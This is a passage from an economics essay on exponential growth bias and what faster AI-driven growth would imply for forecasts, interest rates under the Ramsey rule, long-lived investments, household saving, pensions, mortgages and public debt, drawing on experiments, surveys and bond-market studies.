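Part of the problem is that people don't estimate the two paths separately before comparing them. Schonger and Sele asked people to estimate the cases on each path and the cases avoided, and varied the order of the questions. In the doubling-time group, for every 100 cases added to the difference between a person's separate estimates, their direct answer about cases avoided rose by only 14 if that question came first, but by 81 if it came last. In the growth-rate group, the figures were 37 and 69. Estimating each path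 first therefore made people's answers more consistent, although the separate estimates could still be far too low.

Schonger and Sele's earlier paper, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), suggests asking how much time a measure gains instead of how many cases it avoids. If measures lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to 8, ten doublings take 80 days instead of 30, so the measures gain 50 days. The question about time is much easier because the time needed for a given number of doublings is proportional to the doubling time. Planners can use the same method for output, which reaches 32 times today's level after ten years if it doubles every two years and after 35 years if it doubles every seven.

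#### Small steps and falling numbers

Most people can calculate one period of growth and could in principle reach the right answer by repeating that step, but they rarely do so without prompting. Levy and Tasoff asked what starting sum, growing for nine periods, would match another that grew at the same rate for ten. People needed to calculate only one period of growth to find the answer, but just 19% got it right, and 67% made the error expected from the bias.

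The size of the step also affects how easy growth is to calculate. Writing down 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 for five doublings is easier than adding 10.4% ten times in one's head, which is slow and error-prone. But doubling is no longer a convenient step when the growth rate changes, because the doublings then take different amounts of time.

Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people make much smaller errors with falling numbers than with rising ones. Economic growth could therefore be described as a fall in the work needed to produce something. If output per hour doubled every two years, what now takes eight hours of work would take four hours after two years and 15 minutes after ten. But even with falling numbers, only about a quarter of participants gave the correct answer. The title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced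 by having more data* indicates that showing people more points from a rising series didn't help, so a longer history of growth probably won't correct their intuition.

#### Charts

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal percentage changes. The distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 16 to 32, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in charts and found that they extended linear trends accurately and with little bias. A logarithmic axis lets people apply that skill to exponential growth.

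Readers who overlook the axis can also misread the straight line. After ten years, the line for a two-year doubling has risen three and a half times as far as the line for a seven-year doubling, but output on the faster path is 12 times as large. Logarithmic charts show whether growth is speeding up, but readers who want to know how large the economy will be still need the numbers.

In their survey, Levy and Tasoff gave 185 participants a chart of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates, and gave the other 384 no chart. The two groups were about equally accurate, even though the chart made some of the questions almost trivial. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who would have benefited were already using other tools.

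#### Calculators and spreadsheets

Only 6% of the people in that survey said they had used an online calculator. Their median α was 0.96, compared with 0.56 for people who had not. The gap may be partly due to other differences between people who think to use a calculator and people who don't.

In the laboratory experiment, students offered to pay an average of $4.59 per question for a spreadsheet, but those randomly assigned one did not give significantly better answers. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic, but the user still has to know what to enter. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer likewise distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator can remove, from conceptual errors, which it cannot.

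#### Explanations and projections

Direct explanations have worked better in a few experiments. Levy and Tasoff cite a study in rural China in which explaining compounding face to face, together with financial advice, had a large effect on saving. McKenzie and Liersch found that students and employees wanted to save more after seeing how savings compound. People who see a projected balance don't have to calculate it themselves, but the balance would be misleading if the assumed rate of return were.

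In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by 45.7%. Correcting the error raised support for social distancing. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the work with German students eight months later and found the bias about as strong, even after months of news about exponential spread. One simple educational intervention reduced it.

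Someone reading an economic forecast would probably do best to convert the growth rate into a doubling time, count the doublings and write down the result of each. This avoids most of the errors people made in these experiments, provided the forecast's growth rate is right.

### When growth is about to level off

People can also make the opposite mistake and extend exponential growth that is about to slow. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes eventually meet some limit. A common way to describe this is logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls as output approaches a limit K:

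growth rate = r(1 − Y/K)

When output Y is far below K, the growth rate is close to r and the curve looks exponential. As Y approaches K, growth slows to a stop.

Suppose output starts at 1, r is the continuous growth rate for a two-year doubling, and the limit is 33. The table compares logistic growth with exponential growth and with a straight line that adds 1 every two years.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, with a limit of 33 | Straight line |
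|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 16.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32 | 11 |

After four years, logistic output is only 8% below exponential output, a gap that ordinary errors in economic data could hide. After twenty years, the exponential forecast is 32 times too high, while the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of three. A person who ignored compounding would, by luck, have made the better forecast.

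Some psychologists think people underestimate rising trends partly because they have learned that most real growth slows down. That expectation is reasonable when someone is continuing a series of numbers with no other information. It can't explain the answers about past coronavirus cases, because that growth had already happened. It is also a poor reason to underestimate growth when the question states that cases double every three days.

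People who understand compounding can still make the opposite mistake of overlooking the limits to growth. The population curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 was mathematically sound, but it failed as a forecast. A forecaster of output has to estimate limits such as energy, construction times and the work left to people, which can't be worked out from the formula for exponential growth.

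### Do people close to AI expect too much growth?

Moll and Imas think some people close to AI make a different mistake, which is to extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. This is their main explanation for forecasts of double-digit growth. They also suggest motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models.

A simple example shows how the first mistake could arise. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its output every year, while everything else grows by 2%. People who work in that industry are already used to very fast growth, yet the whole economy grows by only 3% in the first year. If these rates continued, it would grow by almost 15% in the fifth year, because the industry would by then be a large part of the total. Extrapolating from one's surroundings can therefore be right, but it assumes that the industry can keep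 doubling and that buyers will keep paying something like the old prices for its output.

Surveys give only limited support to the idea that working near AI inflates expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, employees of AI companies had the same median growth forecast as economists. Economists might also be extrapolating from what they are used to, since American output per person has grown at a fairly steady average rate since about 1870. Either way, knowing why someone believes a forecast doesn't show whether it is wrong.

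Exponential growth bias leads people to forecast too little output when they start from a growth rate, but it can also make them forecast too high a growth rate when they start from a level of output. Suppose someone expects output to triple in 15 years. Dividing the 200% increase by 15 gives 13.3% a year, but because growth compounds, tripling requires only 7.6%. At 13.3%, output would grow more than sixfold. This supports Moll and Imas's advice to start with the level of output, as long as the forecaster then uses the compound growth formula.

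### What the record of AI forecasts shows

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on other questions underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

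Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Forecasts of adoption and sales were also too low, but by less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

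Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. The first, which resembles exponential growth bias, is that he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The second, which is unrelated to compounding, is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the evidence he had, even though the faster trend continued.

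His scoring covers a short period, and the misses are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast trend could explain many of them. The opposite mistake, overestimating growth, can also become possible quickly. AI's score on FrontierMath more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, from 40% to 94%, but it can't double again because the maximum is 100%.

The record is much less informative about GDP. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Their accuracy so far is not evidence for slow growth over fast growth in the 2030s, because people who expect explosive growth did not generally expect it by 2026 either. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario differs little from its other two until after 2027.

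People have underestimated AI, which is some reason to expect its economic effects sooner. But economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey raised their median growth forecast by only about one percentage point, even for a scenario with far more capable AI by 2030. A critic who thinks they are wrong has to challenge their assumptions about adoption, investment and the work that people will still do.

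Exponential growth bias can't settle the dispute between economists and AI developers, because they disagree about the growth rate itself. Most of the experiments gave participants the rate and tested whether they could work out the result. An economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% a year and knows that this doubles output in 28 years has not made the mistake that Levy and Tasoff measured. Anyone who blames the forecast on exponential growth bias is assuming that the economy will grow faster, which is what they need to prove.

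## Interest rates, long-lived investments and public debt

People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow now. If most people expected output to double every few years, many would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise. That would change which power stations are worth building, what a mortgage costs and whether a government can afford its debt.

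### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually link growth to interest rates with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, includes the chance of dying before the money arrives, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when θ is 1 and a quarter as much when θ is 2.

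The rule gives the interest rate at which lending a dollar and spending it are equally attractive. A dollar lent for t years grows to e^(rt) dollars. By then the lender consumes e^(gt) times as much, so each dollar is worth e^(−θgt) times as much to her, and impatience multiplies that by a further e^(−ρt). The two options are equal in value when e^(rt) × e^(−θgt) × e^(−ρt) = 1, which requires r = ρ + θg. All rates are compounded continuously.

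With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a seven-year doubling implies a real interest rate of about 11%, and a two-year doubling about 36%. The table assumes that consumption per person grows as fast as output.

| Doubling time (years) | Real interest rate if θ = 1 | If θ = 2 | Value today of $1 due in 10 years (θ = 1) | Due in 30 years (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 67 cents | 31 cents |
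| 10 | 7.9% | 14.9% | 45 cents | 9 cents |
| 7 | 10.9% | 20.8% | 34 cents | 4 cents |
| 3.5 | 20.8% | 40.6% | 12 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 2 | 35.7% | 70.3% | 3 cents | 0.002 cents |

If incomes double every seven years, people will be 19.5 times as rich after 30 years. An extra dollar will then give them about as much satisfaction as 5 cents gives people today, and discounting for impatience reduces that value by another 25%.

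Nobody knows θ well. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that the usual assumptions imply a θ between 0.5 and 5. The paper's own estimates, from bond yields and growth forecasts in many countries, average about 0.5. A θ of 0.5 would put the real rate near 6% if output doubles in seven years and near 18% if it doubles in two. Binder's model of saving uses the same rule in reverse to calculate growth from the return on capital. With his values, capital earns a real return of 59% a year in an economy that doubles in a little over two years.

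### When the rule fails

The simple rule assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, and the rule gains another term:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where V is the variance of yearly growth. If θ is 1 and growth typically strays 20 percentage points from its average, this lowers the interest rate by 2 points. Canceling the whole effect of a seven-year doubling would take swings of about 44 points, so ordinary ups and downs would weaken the rule without overturning it.

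Unequal gains are a bigger problem. The growth rate in the formula applies to the people who buy and sell safe bonds, and AI might make a few owners of capital rich while everyone else fears for their wages. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by the economist Caleb Maresca. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

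An earlier paper by the same economist, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), found the opposite. It assumes that each household's share of future AI labor will be proportional to its wealth, so households compete to accumulate wealth before the AI systems arrive. This competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. So even the direction of the effect can depend on who gets the gains.

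Limits on borrowing also affect interest rates. A student who expects to be rich at 40 can't spend that money now if no bank will lend to her. Chow and colleagues show that, in a simple case where nobody can borrow and each person's income is risky, the interest rate is lower at every growth rate but rises as steeply with growth.

The link between growth and interest rates could disappear if getting richer didn't make an extra dollar less valuable. That would happen if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbors', or if new goods worth buying kept appearing. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". These exceptions seem unlikely to hold completely, since most people care about more than their rank.

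### What bond markets seem to expect

Chow and colleagues used the rule to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Long-term real interest rates should be very high if investors expect explosive growth. They should also be high if investors expect AI to wipe out humanity, because people would then have little reason to save. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so in the original version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

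They support the rule with data from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Across countries, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. But growth forecasts explained only about a quarter of the variation in rates, and less in most of their other tests. The data also include no growth rates near 10% or 40%, so applying the rule to such rates, where it matters most, relies on theory.

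Real rates have risen a lot since late 2021. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds fell as low as −0.44% in November 2021 (*30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). It reached 3.02% on August 20, 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026), and was still about 2.95% in late September, according to Kotok's later figures. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

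With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a real rate of 3% implies growth of 2% per person, or a doubling time of 35 years. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what growth of 30% would produce. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

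#### How much probability can a low rate hide?

Long-term interest rates can be fairly low even when investors think much faster growth is possible. Suppose they see a 20% chance that output is about to start doubling every two years, and an 80% chance that output per person keeps growing at 1.7% a year. In the fast case, a dollar due in 30 years is worth almost nothing today, so a bond that pays it should cost about 80% of what it would if fast growth were impossible. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the interest rate only from 2.7% to 3.4%. A 50% chance of fast growth would raise it to 5.0%.

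Ten-year bonds are a more sensitive test because the same discount is spread over fewer years. A 20% chance of two-year doublings starting immediately would raise the ten-year rate to 4.8%, well above the actual 2.9%, but a boom beginning in the mid-2030s would barely affect it. Bond prices in late 2026 are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth and do not expect it within a few years, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of it later.

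#### Why have rates risen?

Ten-year yields may have risen in 2026 because investors have begun to expect faster growth. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan suggests that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to companies' AI spending plans. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise was in real rates rather than expected inflation, as this explanation would require.

Many other factors could explain higher US government bond yields. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists worries about inflation, the Federal Reserve's credibility and, above all, US government debt. It adds that government borrowing costs have also risen in most other large rich countries. Lustig argues in *America's Risky Debt* (2026) that investors no longer pay as much for the safety of US government bonds. If so, part of the yield compensates them for fiscal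 risk.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate these causes. They used four daily estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The study added up the changes in its estimates over three-day windows around different kinds of news. They found that fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news. Most of the increase remains unexplained.

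Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern around the releases of 30 leading AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell most around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

Under the Ramsey rule, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of catastrophe. With θ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. That seems an odd response to better AI, and they accept that other explanations fit equally well: the gains may go to people who don't set bond prices, rich owners may save most of them, or faster growth may make government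 debt safer. They also cite Wachter and Wachter, who by contrast infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' investment.

### Lead times and what to build

A company planning a power station has to estimate what demand will be when the station opens. The longer the project's lead time is relative to the economy's doubling time, the further off today's demand will be. If the lead time is L years and the doubling time is T years, output grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the station is ready.

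| Lead time (years) | Growth with a 23.4-year doubling | With a 7-year doubling | With a 3.5-year doubling | With a 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 7 | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 15 | 1.6-fold | 4.4-fold | 20-fold | 181-fold |

While a power station that takes seven years to build is under construction, the economy doubles if its doubling time is seven years and grows about 11-fold if it is two years. If demand for electricity keeps pace, a station sized for today's customers will be far too small when it opens, which is a reason to build much more capacity.

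But the same growth makes the station's future income worth much less today. The next table shows how much an asset must earn each year, as a share of its cost, for its owner to break even. It assumes that the owner pays the full cost at the start, that annual income is constant from then on, and that the Ramsey rule holds with θ = 1.

| Asset | Today's real rate of 3% | 7-year doubling (10.9%) | 2-year doubling (35.7%) |
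|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years to build, 40 years of use | 5% | 24% | 433% |
| One year to build, five years of use | 22% | 29% | 61% |

At today's interest rate, the long-lived asset can cover its cost with about a quarter of the annual income that the short-lived one needs. If output doubles every two years, it needs seven times as much as the short-lived one, mostly because of the seven-year wait. At an interest rate of 36%, lasting 40 years instead of five adds little value, because income after the first few years is so heavily discounted.

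High demand and high interest rates therefore favor assets that a company can build quickly, replace soon and expand in small steps. The owner of a site with spare land and a large grid connection can add generators as customers arrive, deciding on each addition separately. Binder's design for thin solar panels that last only a year follows the same logic.

Some projects have no quick alternative. A long transmission line, for example, still needs permission from every district it crosses. If investors all avoided such projects, the shortage would raise prices until some of the projects became profitable. How far prices would have to rise depends mainly on whether builders could shorten the lead time.

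If an asset's income grows with the economy and θ is 1, growth cancels out of the asset's present value, and its future income is discounted only for impatience. Land might behave this way because nobody can make more of it. Chow and colleagues think that the price of land could rise sharply if AI replaced labor but could not replace land, although higher interest rates would push it down.

The effect on share prices is just as unclear. Under the Ramsey rule, the denominator in the earlier formula for an asset's value, D / (r − g), is ρ + (θ − 1)g, so faster growth raises the value of shares if θ is below 1 and lowers it if θ is above 1. This result applies to shares in the whole economy. A single AI company could gain or lose far more, and one that isn't publicly traded would not appear in the stock market.

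#### Data centers

Technology companies made large long-term commitments in 2026. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) estimated spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expected nearly $1 trillion in 2027. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported Bloomberg's count of future commitments by five large companies, which included leases of up to 30 years.

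If a company signs a 30-year lease at a rent that rises only with inflation, its payments are worth about 20 years' rent paid today at a real interest rate of 3%. They are worth about 9 years' rent if output doubles every seven years, and less than 3 if it doubles every two. The tenant's sales would probably have grown as well, so a long lease at a fixed real rent is cheap for the tenant if growth speeds up.

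If growth stays ordinary, the lease is expensive, and the tenant may owe decades of rent on capacity it can't fill. These commitments add to the risk companies already take by betting on AI. A shorter lease with options to renew would cost more per year but limit that loss. Chips become outdated long before the building does, so most of their income comes early and higher interest rates reduce their value less.

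The landlord is on the other side of the bet, as are investors who buy the companies' long-term bonds. Fortune (2026) reported that US companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. Lenders demanded hardly more interest on AI-related bonds than on government debt. If the investment financed by these bonds produced a boom, anyone holding a fixed-rate 30-year bond would do badly. A bond with a single payment due in 30 years would lose 91% of its value if real rates rose from 3% to 10.9%.

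### What households might do

How a household should respond to faster growth depends on whether it lives on wages or on capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect people who foresee fast-rising incomes to spend more now, though higher interest rates might lead them to save. If output doubles every seven years, workers whose wages keep up with it can expect to be almost twenty times as rich after 30 years and hardly need to save, while those whose wages will stall or disappear need capital more than ever.

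Suppose a household invests $10,000 for 30 years. At a real return of 3%, it ends up with about $25,000. At the Ramsey rate for a seven-year doubling, it ends up with about $263,000. But average incomes grow 19.5-fold over the same 30 years, so the household's savings grow by only 35% relative to average incomes. If it had locked in 3%, its savings would have fallen by 87% relative to average incomes.

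This matters most for people who have only their wages. They can't buy much capital before the boom, and the wages they would use to buy it may be among the first things they lose. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) says that investment in AI pushes interest rates up, while precautionary saving by worried workers pushes them down.

Shares in AI companies could act as insurance, since they might rise just when wages fell. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models this idea. Investors bid up the shares for the protection they offer, so the insurance is expensive. It is also incomplete, because most people can't buy a stake in privately held AI capital. In the model, this creates a case for government transfers that gets stronger as growth speeds up. A diversified fund would probably suit most households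 better than a few AI shares, because the winning companies may not exist yet.

#### Pensions

A pension that rises only with prices keeps its purchasing power but falls behind other people's incomes. US Social Security links a worker's first payment to wages, as Dynan and colleagues explain, and then raises it only with prices. If output and wages both doubled every seven years, someone who retired at 65 would by 85 have a pension worth 14% of its original share of the average wage. She could still buy as much overall, but anything that depended on other people's wages, such as a nurse's time, could be far too expensive for her.

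Pension funds that promise fixed payments and hold matching long-term bonds would be safe, since the bonds and the promises would lose value together. Funds that promise pensions linked to wages would need assets that grow with the economy.

#### Mortgages

Existing borrowers with fixed rates could benefit greatly. If a family's income doubles every seven years, a fixed mortgage payment that starts at 30% of income falls to 15% after seven years and 7.5% after fourteen. The share doesn't fall if the family's wages stall, and a family with an adjustable rate could face much higher payments before its income rises.

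New borrowers would pay more from the start. On a 30-year loan of $100,000 with payments that keep pace with inflation, the yearly cost is about $5,100 at a real rate of 3%, $11,300 at the rate for a seven-year doubling, and $35,700 at the rate for a two-year doubling. A worker unsure of her future wages would therefore take a large risk by borrowing heavily now, even though a fixed-rate loan is a good bet for someone whose income will rise with the economy.

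#### Education

During a four-year degree, the economy would grow by half if output doubled every seven years and quadruple if it doubled every two. If the degree then adds a constant $10,000 a year to wages for 40 years, that extra income is worth about $207,000 at the start of the course at a real interest rate of 3%. It is worth $59,000 at the rate for a seven-year doubling and less than $7,000 at the rate for a two-year doubling.

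A wage premium that grew with the economy would hold its value much better. But AI might also remove the premium by learning the same skills. This favors shorter courses and skills that are useful in many jobs. Dynan and colleagues likewise judge that retraining works best when it is short, close to employers' needs and easy to repeat. (None of this counts the value of learning for its own sake, which might matter more to people who work less.)

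### The arithmetic of public debt

Growth can shrink a government's debt relative to the economy without the government repaying any of it. Let b be debt as a share of GDP and d the primary deficit, which is spending minus revenue, leaving out interest, also as a share of GDP. From one year to the next, the debt ratio changes by about

(r − g)b + d

where r is the average real interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of total output. If debt equals GDP, the interest rate is 3% and growth is 2%, the ratio rises by one percentage point a year even with no primary deficit. If growth is 5%, it falls by two.

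When the growth rate g exceeds the interest rate r, a government can run a primary deficit of d, measured as a share of GDP, forever and its debt ratio still settles at d / (g − r). With a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, debt settles at 75% of GDP if the gap between g and r is four percentage points, and at 300% if the gap is one point.

Faster growth therefore helps only if interest rates rise by less than growth does. Under the simple Ramsey rule with θ at 1, they rise by the same amount, so r − g stays at 1% whether output doubles every seven years or every two. The next table shows what happens to debt that starts at 100% of GDP, assuming no primary deficit, no population growth and interest paid by borrowing more.

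| Interest rate on the debt | Debt after 10 years, 7-year doubling | Debt after 10 years, 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3% for all ten years | 50% of GDP | 4% of GDP |
| Fixed at 3% for five years, then the Ramsey rate with θ = 1 | 74% | 22% |
| Ramsey rate from the start, θ = 0.5 | 67% | 20% |
| Ramsey rate from the start, θ = 1 | 111% | 111% |
| Ramsey rate from the start, θ = 2 | 297% | About 3,500% |

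Rapid growth would quickly shrink old fixed-rate debt relative to output, at the expense of the people who bought the bonds, but refinanced debt may not shrink at all. A government that borrowed for long terms before the boom would therefore gain much more than one that had to refinance every year. The gain would be smaller if the boom brought down inflation, because most government bonds make fixed payments in dollars, and those dollars would then buy more.

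A government facing the interest rates in the last row would raise taxes, cut spending or default long before debt reached 35 times GDP, so that row is not a forecast. But interest rates far above the growth rate are quite possible in an automated economy. In Korinek's lecture, the real interest rate under full automation equals the output of each unit of capital minus the part of that capital that wears out each year. In the earlier example, capital produced half its value each year, a tenth of it wore out and people reinvested 40% of output. The economy grew 10% a year, while the interest rate by Korinek's formula would be 40%. With debt of only 20% of GDP, the government would need a primary surplus of 6% of GDP to keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady.

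If worried workers wanted safe savings, as in Maresca's later model, a government could borrow very cheaply even while companies earned high returns. The outcome for public debt, like the bond-market test, depends on who gets the gains from growth, which is unsettled.

### What budget studies find

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares official projections for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Dynan and colleagues start from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. They add larger effects from AI and assume that tax and spending rules stay the same.

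| Extra annual productivity growth | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years | Change from the CBO projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% of GDP | – |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 136% | −39 points |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% | −49 points |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 81% | −94 points |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as capital income only | 126% | −49 points |

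Inequality on its own improves the budget, because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. But if the extra income goes only to capital, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government collects about 15% of it. New investment is often taxed at low rates, and owners can defer tax on rising share prices until they sell. The shift from wages to capital makes the reduction in debt 45 points smaller, which cancels the benefit of doubling the extra growth. In a further scenario, AI also puts many people out of work. Debt is then about the same as in the scenario with unequal gains, but only because the model assumes that output doesn't fall.

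Lower public spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario. Pensions already in payment rise only with prices, and many other programs don't automatically grow with the economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that this gain may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept revenue and most kinds of spending fairly stable as a share of GDP. Interest rates matter less at these growth rates. Dynan and colleagues assume that rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth, and if rates didn't rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

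In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron use the CBO's published rules of thumb and get a somewhat larger effect. An extra half a percentage point of growth holds debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. They calculate that when growth slows, government spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue, so bondholders gain a great deal from faster growth. This could explain why yields fall when companies release better AI models, but only if investors trust Congress not to give the windfall away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

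The growth rates in these studies are all far too low to double output in ten years. An extra percentage point would raise US growth from about 2% a year to 3%, which would double output in 23 years. Scaling the results up to a seven-year doubling would be a mistake, because the spending rules behind most of the savings would then leave pensions and public services so far behind private incomes that voters would probably demand new rules.

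In a very fast boom, some of the income that now goes to wages could also shift to capital, along with the new income from growth. Korinek and colleagues put labor's share of US income at about 60%. If the government took 25% of wages and 15% of capital income, it would collect 21% of GDP. If labor's share fell to 30%, it would collect 18%. If output doubled every seven years, growth would make up the lost revenue in about a year and a half, so the government could still pay for everything it buys today. Revenue would fall short if public salaries, health care or support for displaced workers grew along with the economy, and the government would then need to tax capital more heavily or own some of it.

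To ease the burden of public debt, growth also has to take a form that governments can tax. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) warns that AI could follow earlier digital technology in giving people valuable services for little or no money, which adds nothing to tax receipts. It cites the economist Arnold Kling, who predicted more than twenty years ago that economic growth would make America's debt look small by 2040. He thought the government could easily afford its promises if output per person grew more than fivefold by 2025, but by the foundation's figures it grew by about 60%.

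## Making plans when the growth rate is uncertain

Budget studies work out what happens at each growth rate, but a finance ministry or a power company has to choose a plan before it knows which rate it will get. Suppose there is a 20% chance that output is about to start doubling every two years, and an 80% chance that it keeps doubling every 23 years. (At 20%, the bet on 15% growth breaks even, but two-year doublings need much faster growth, so the figure is only an illustration here.) After ten years, output is 32 times today's level in the fast case and 1.35 times in the slow case. The average is

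0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 1.35 = 7.5

while the median is 1.35, because the slow case is more likely than not.

| Years from now | Fast case | Slow case | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.35 | 7.5 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.83 | 206 | 1.83 |

A plan made for the average suits neither the slow case nor the fast one. If electricity demand grows at the same rate as output, a power company that builds for 7.5 times today's demand will have 5.5 times the capacity it needs in the slow case and less than a quarter of what it needs in the fast case.

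The answer also depends on what the forecaster averages. Averaging the two continuous growth rates gives annual growth of 9.8%, which would multiply output by only 2.5 in ten years. Averaging the two doubling times gives 18.8 years, which would multiply output by 1.4 over the same period. A planner therefore learns very little from a single figure for "expected growth".

Average output also seems to accelerate, although the growth rate is constant in each case. It grows 9.8% a year at first and 35% a year by the tenth year, because the fast case makes up an increasing share of the total.

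An insurer can safely plan for the average number of house fires because it covers thousands of houses, but the world economy follows only one path. A planner should therefore work out what each plan would cost at each possible growth rate and then average those costs, rather than plan for the average growth rate.

### Mistaking the average for the typical outcome

People often miss the gap between the average and the median of a compounding quantity. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) told 69 students in Berlin about an asset worth 10,000 that would gain 70% or lose 60%, with equal chances, in each of twelve periods. Each student could win €20 by betting on the right range for its final value.

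An asset starts at 10,000 and is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60% in each of 12 periods. The average change is a gain of 5% a period, which compounds to an average final value of about 18,000. But a gain and a loss together leave only 68% of the starting value, so the median outcome, with six of each, is 989. A few paths with many gains account for most of the average.

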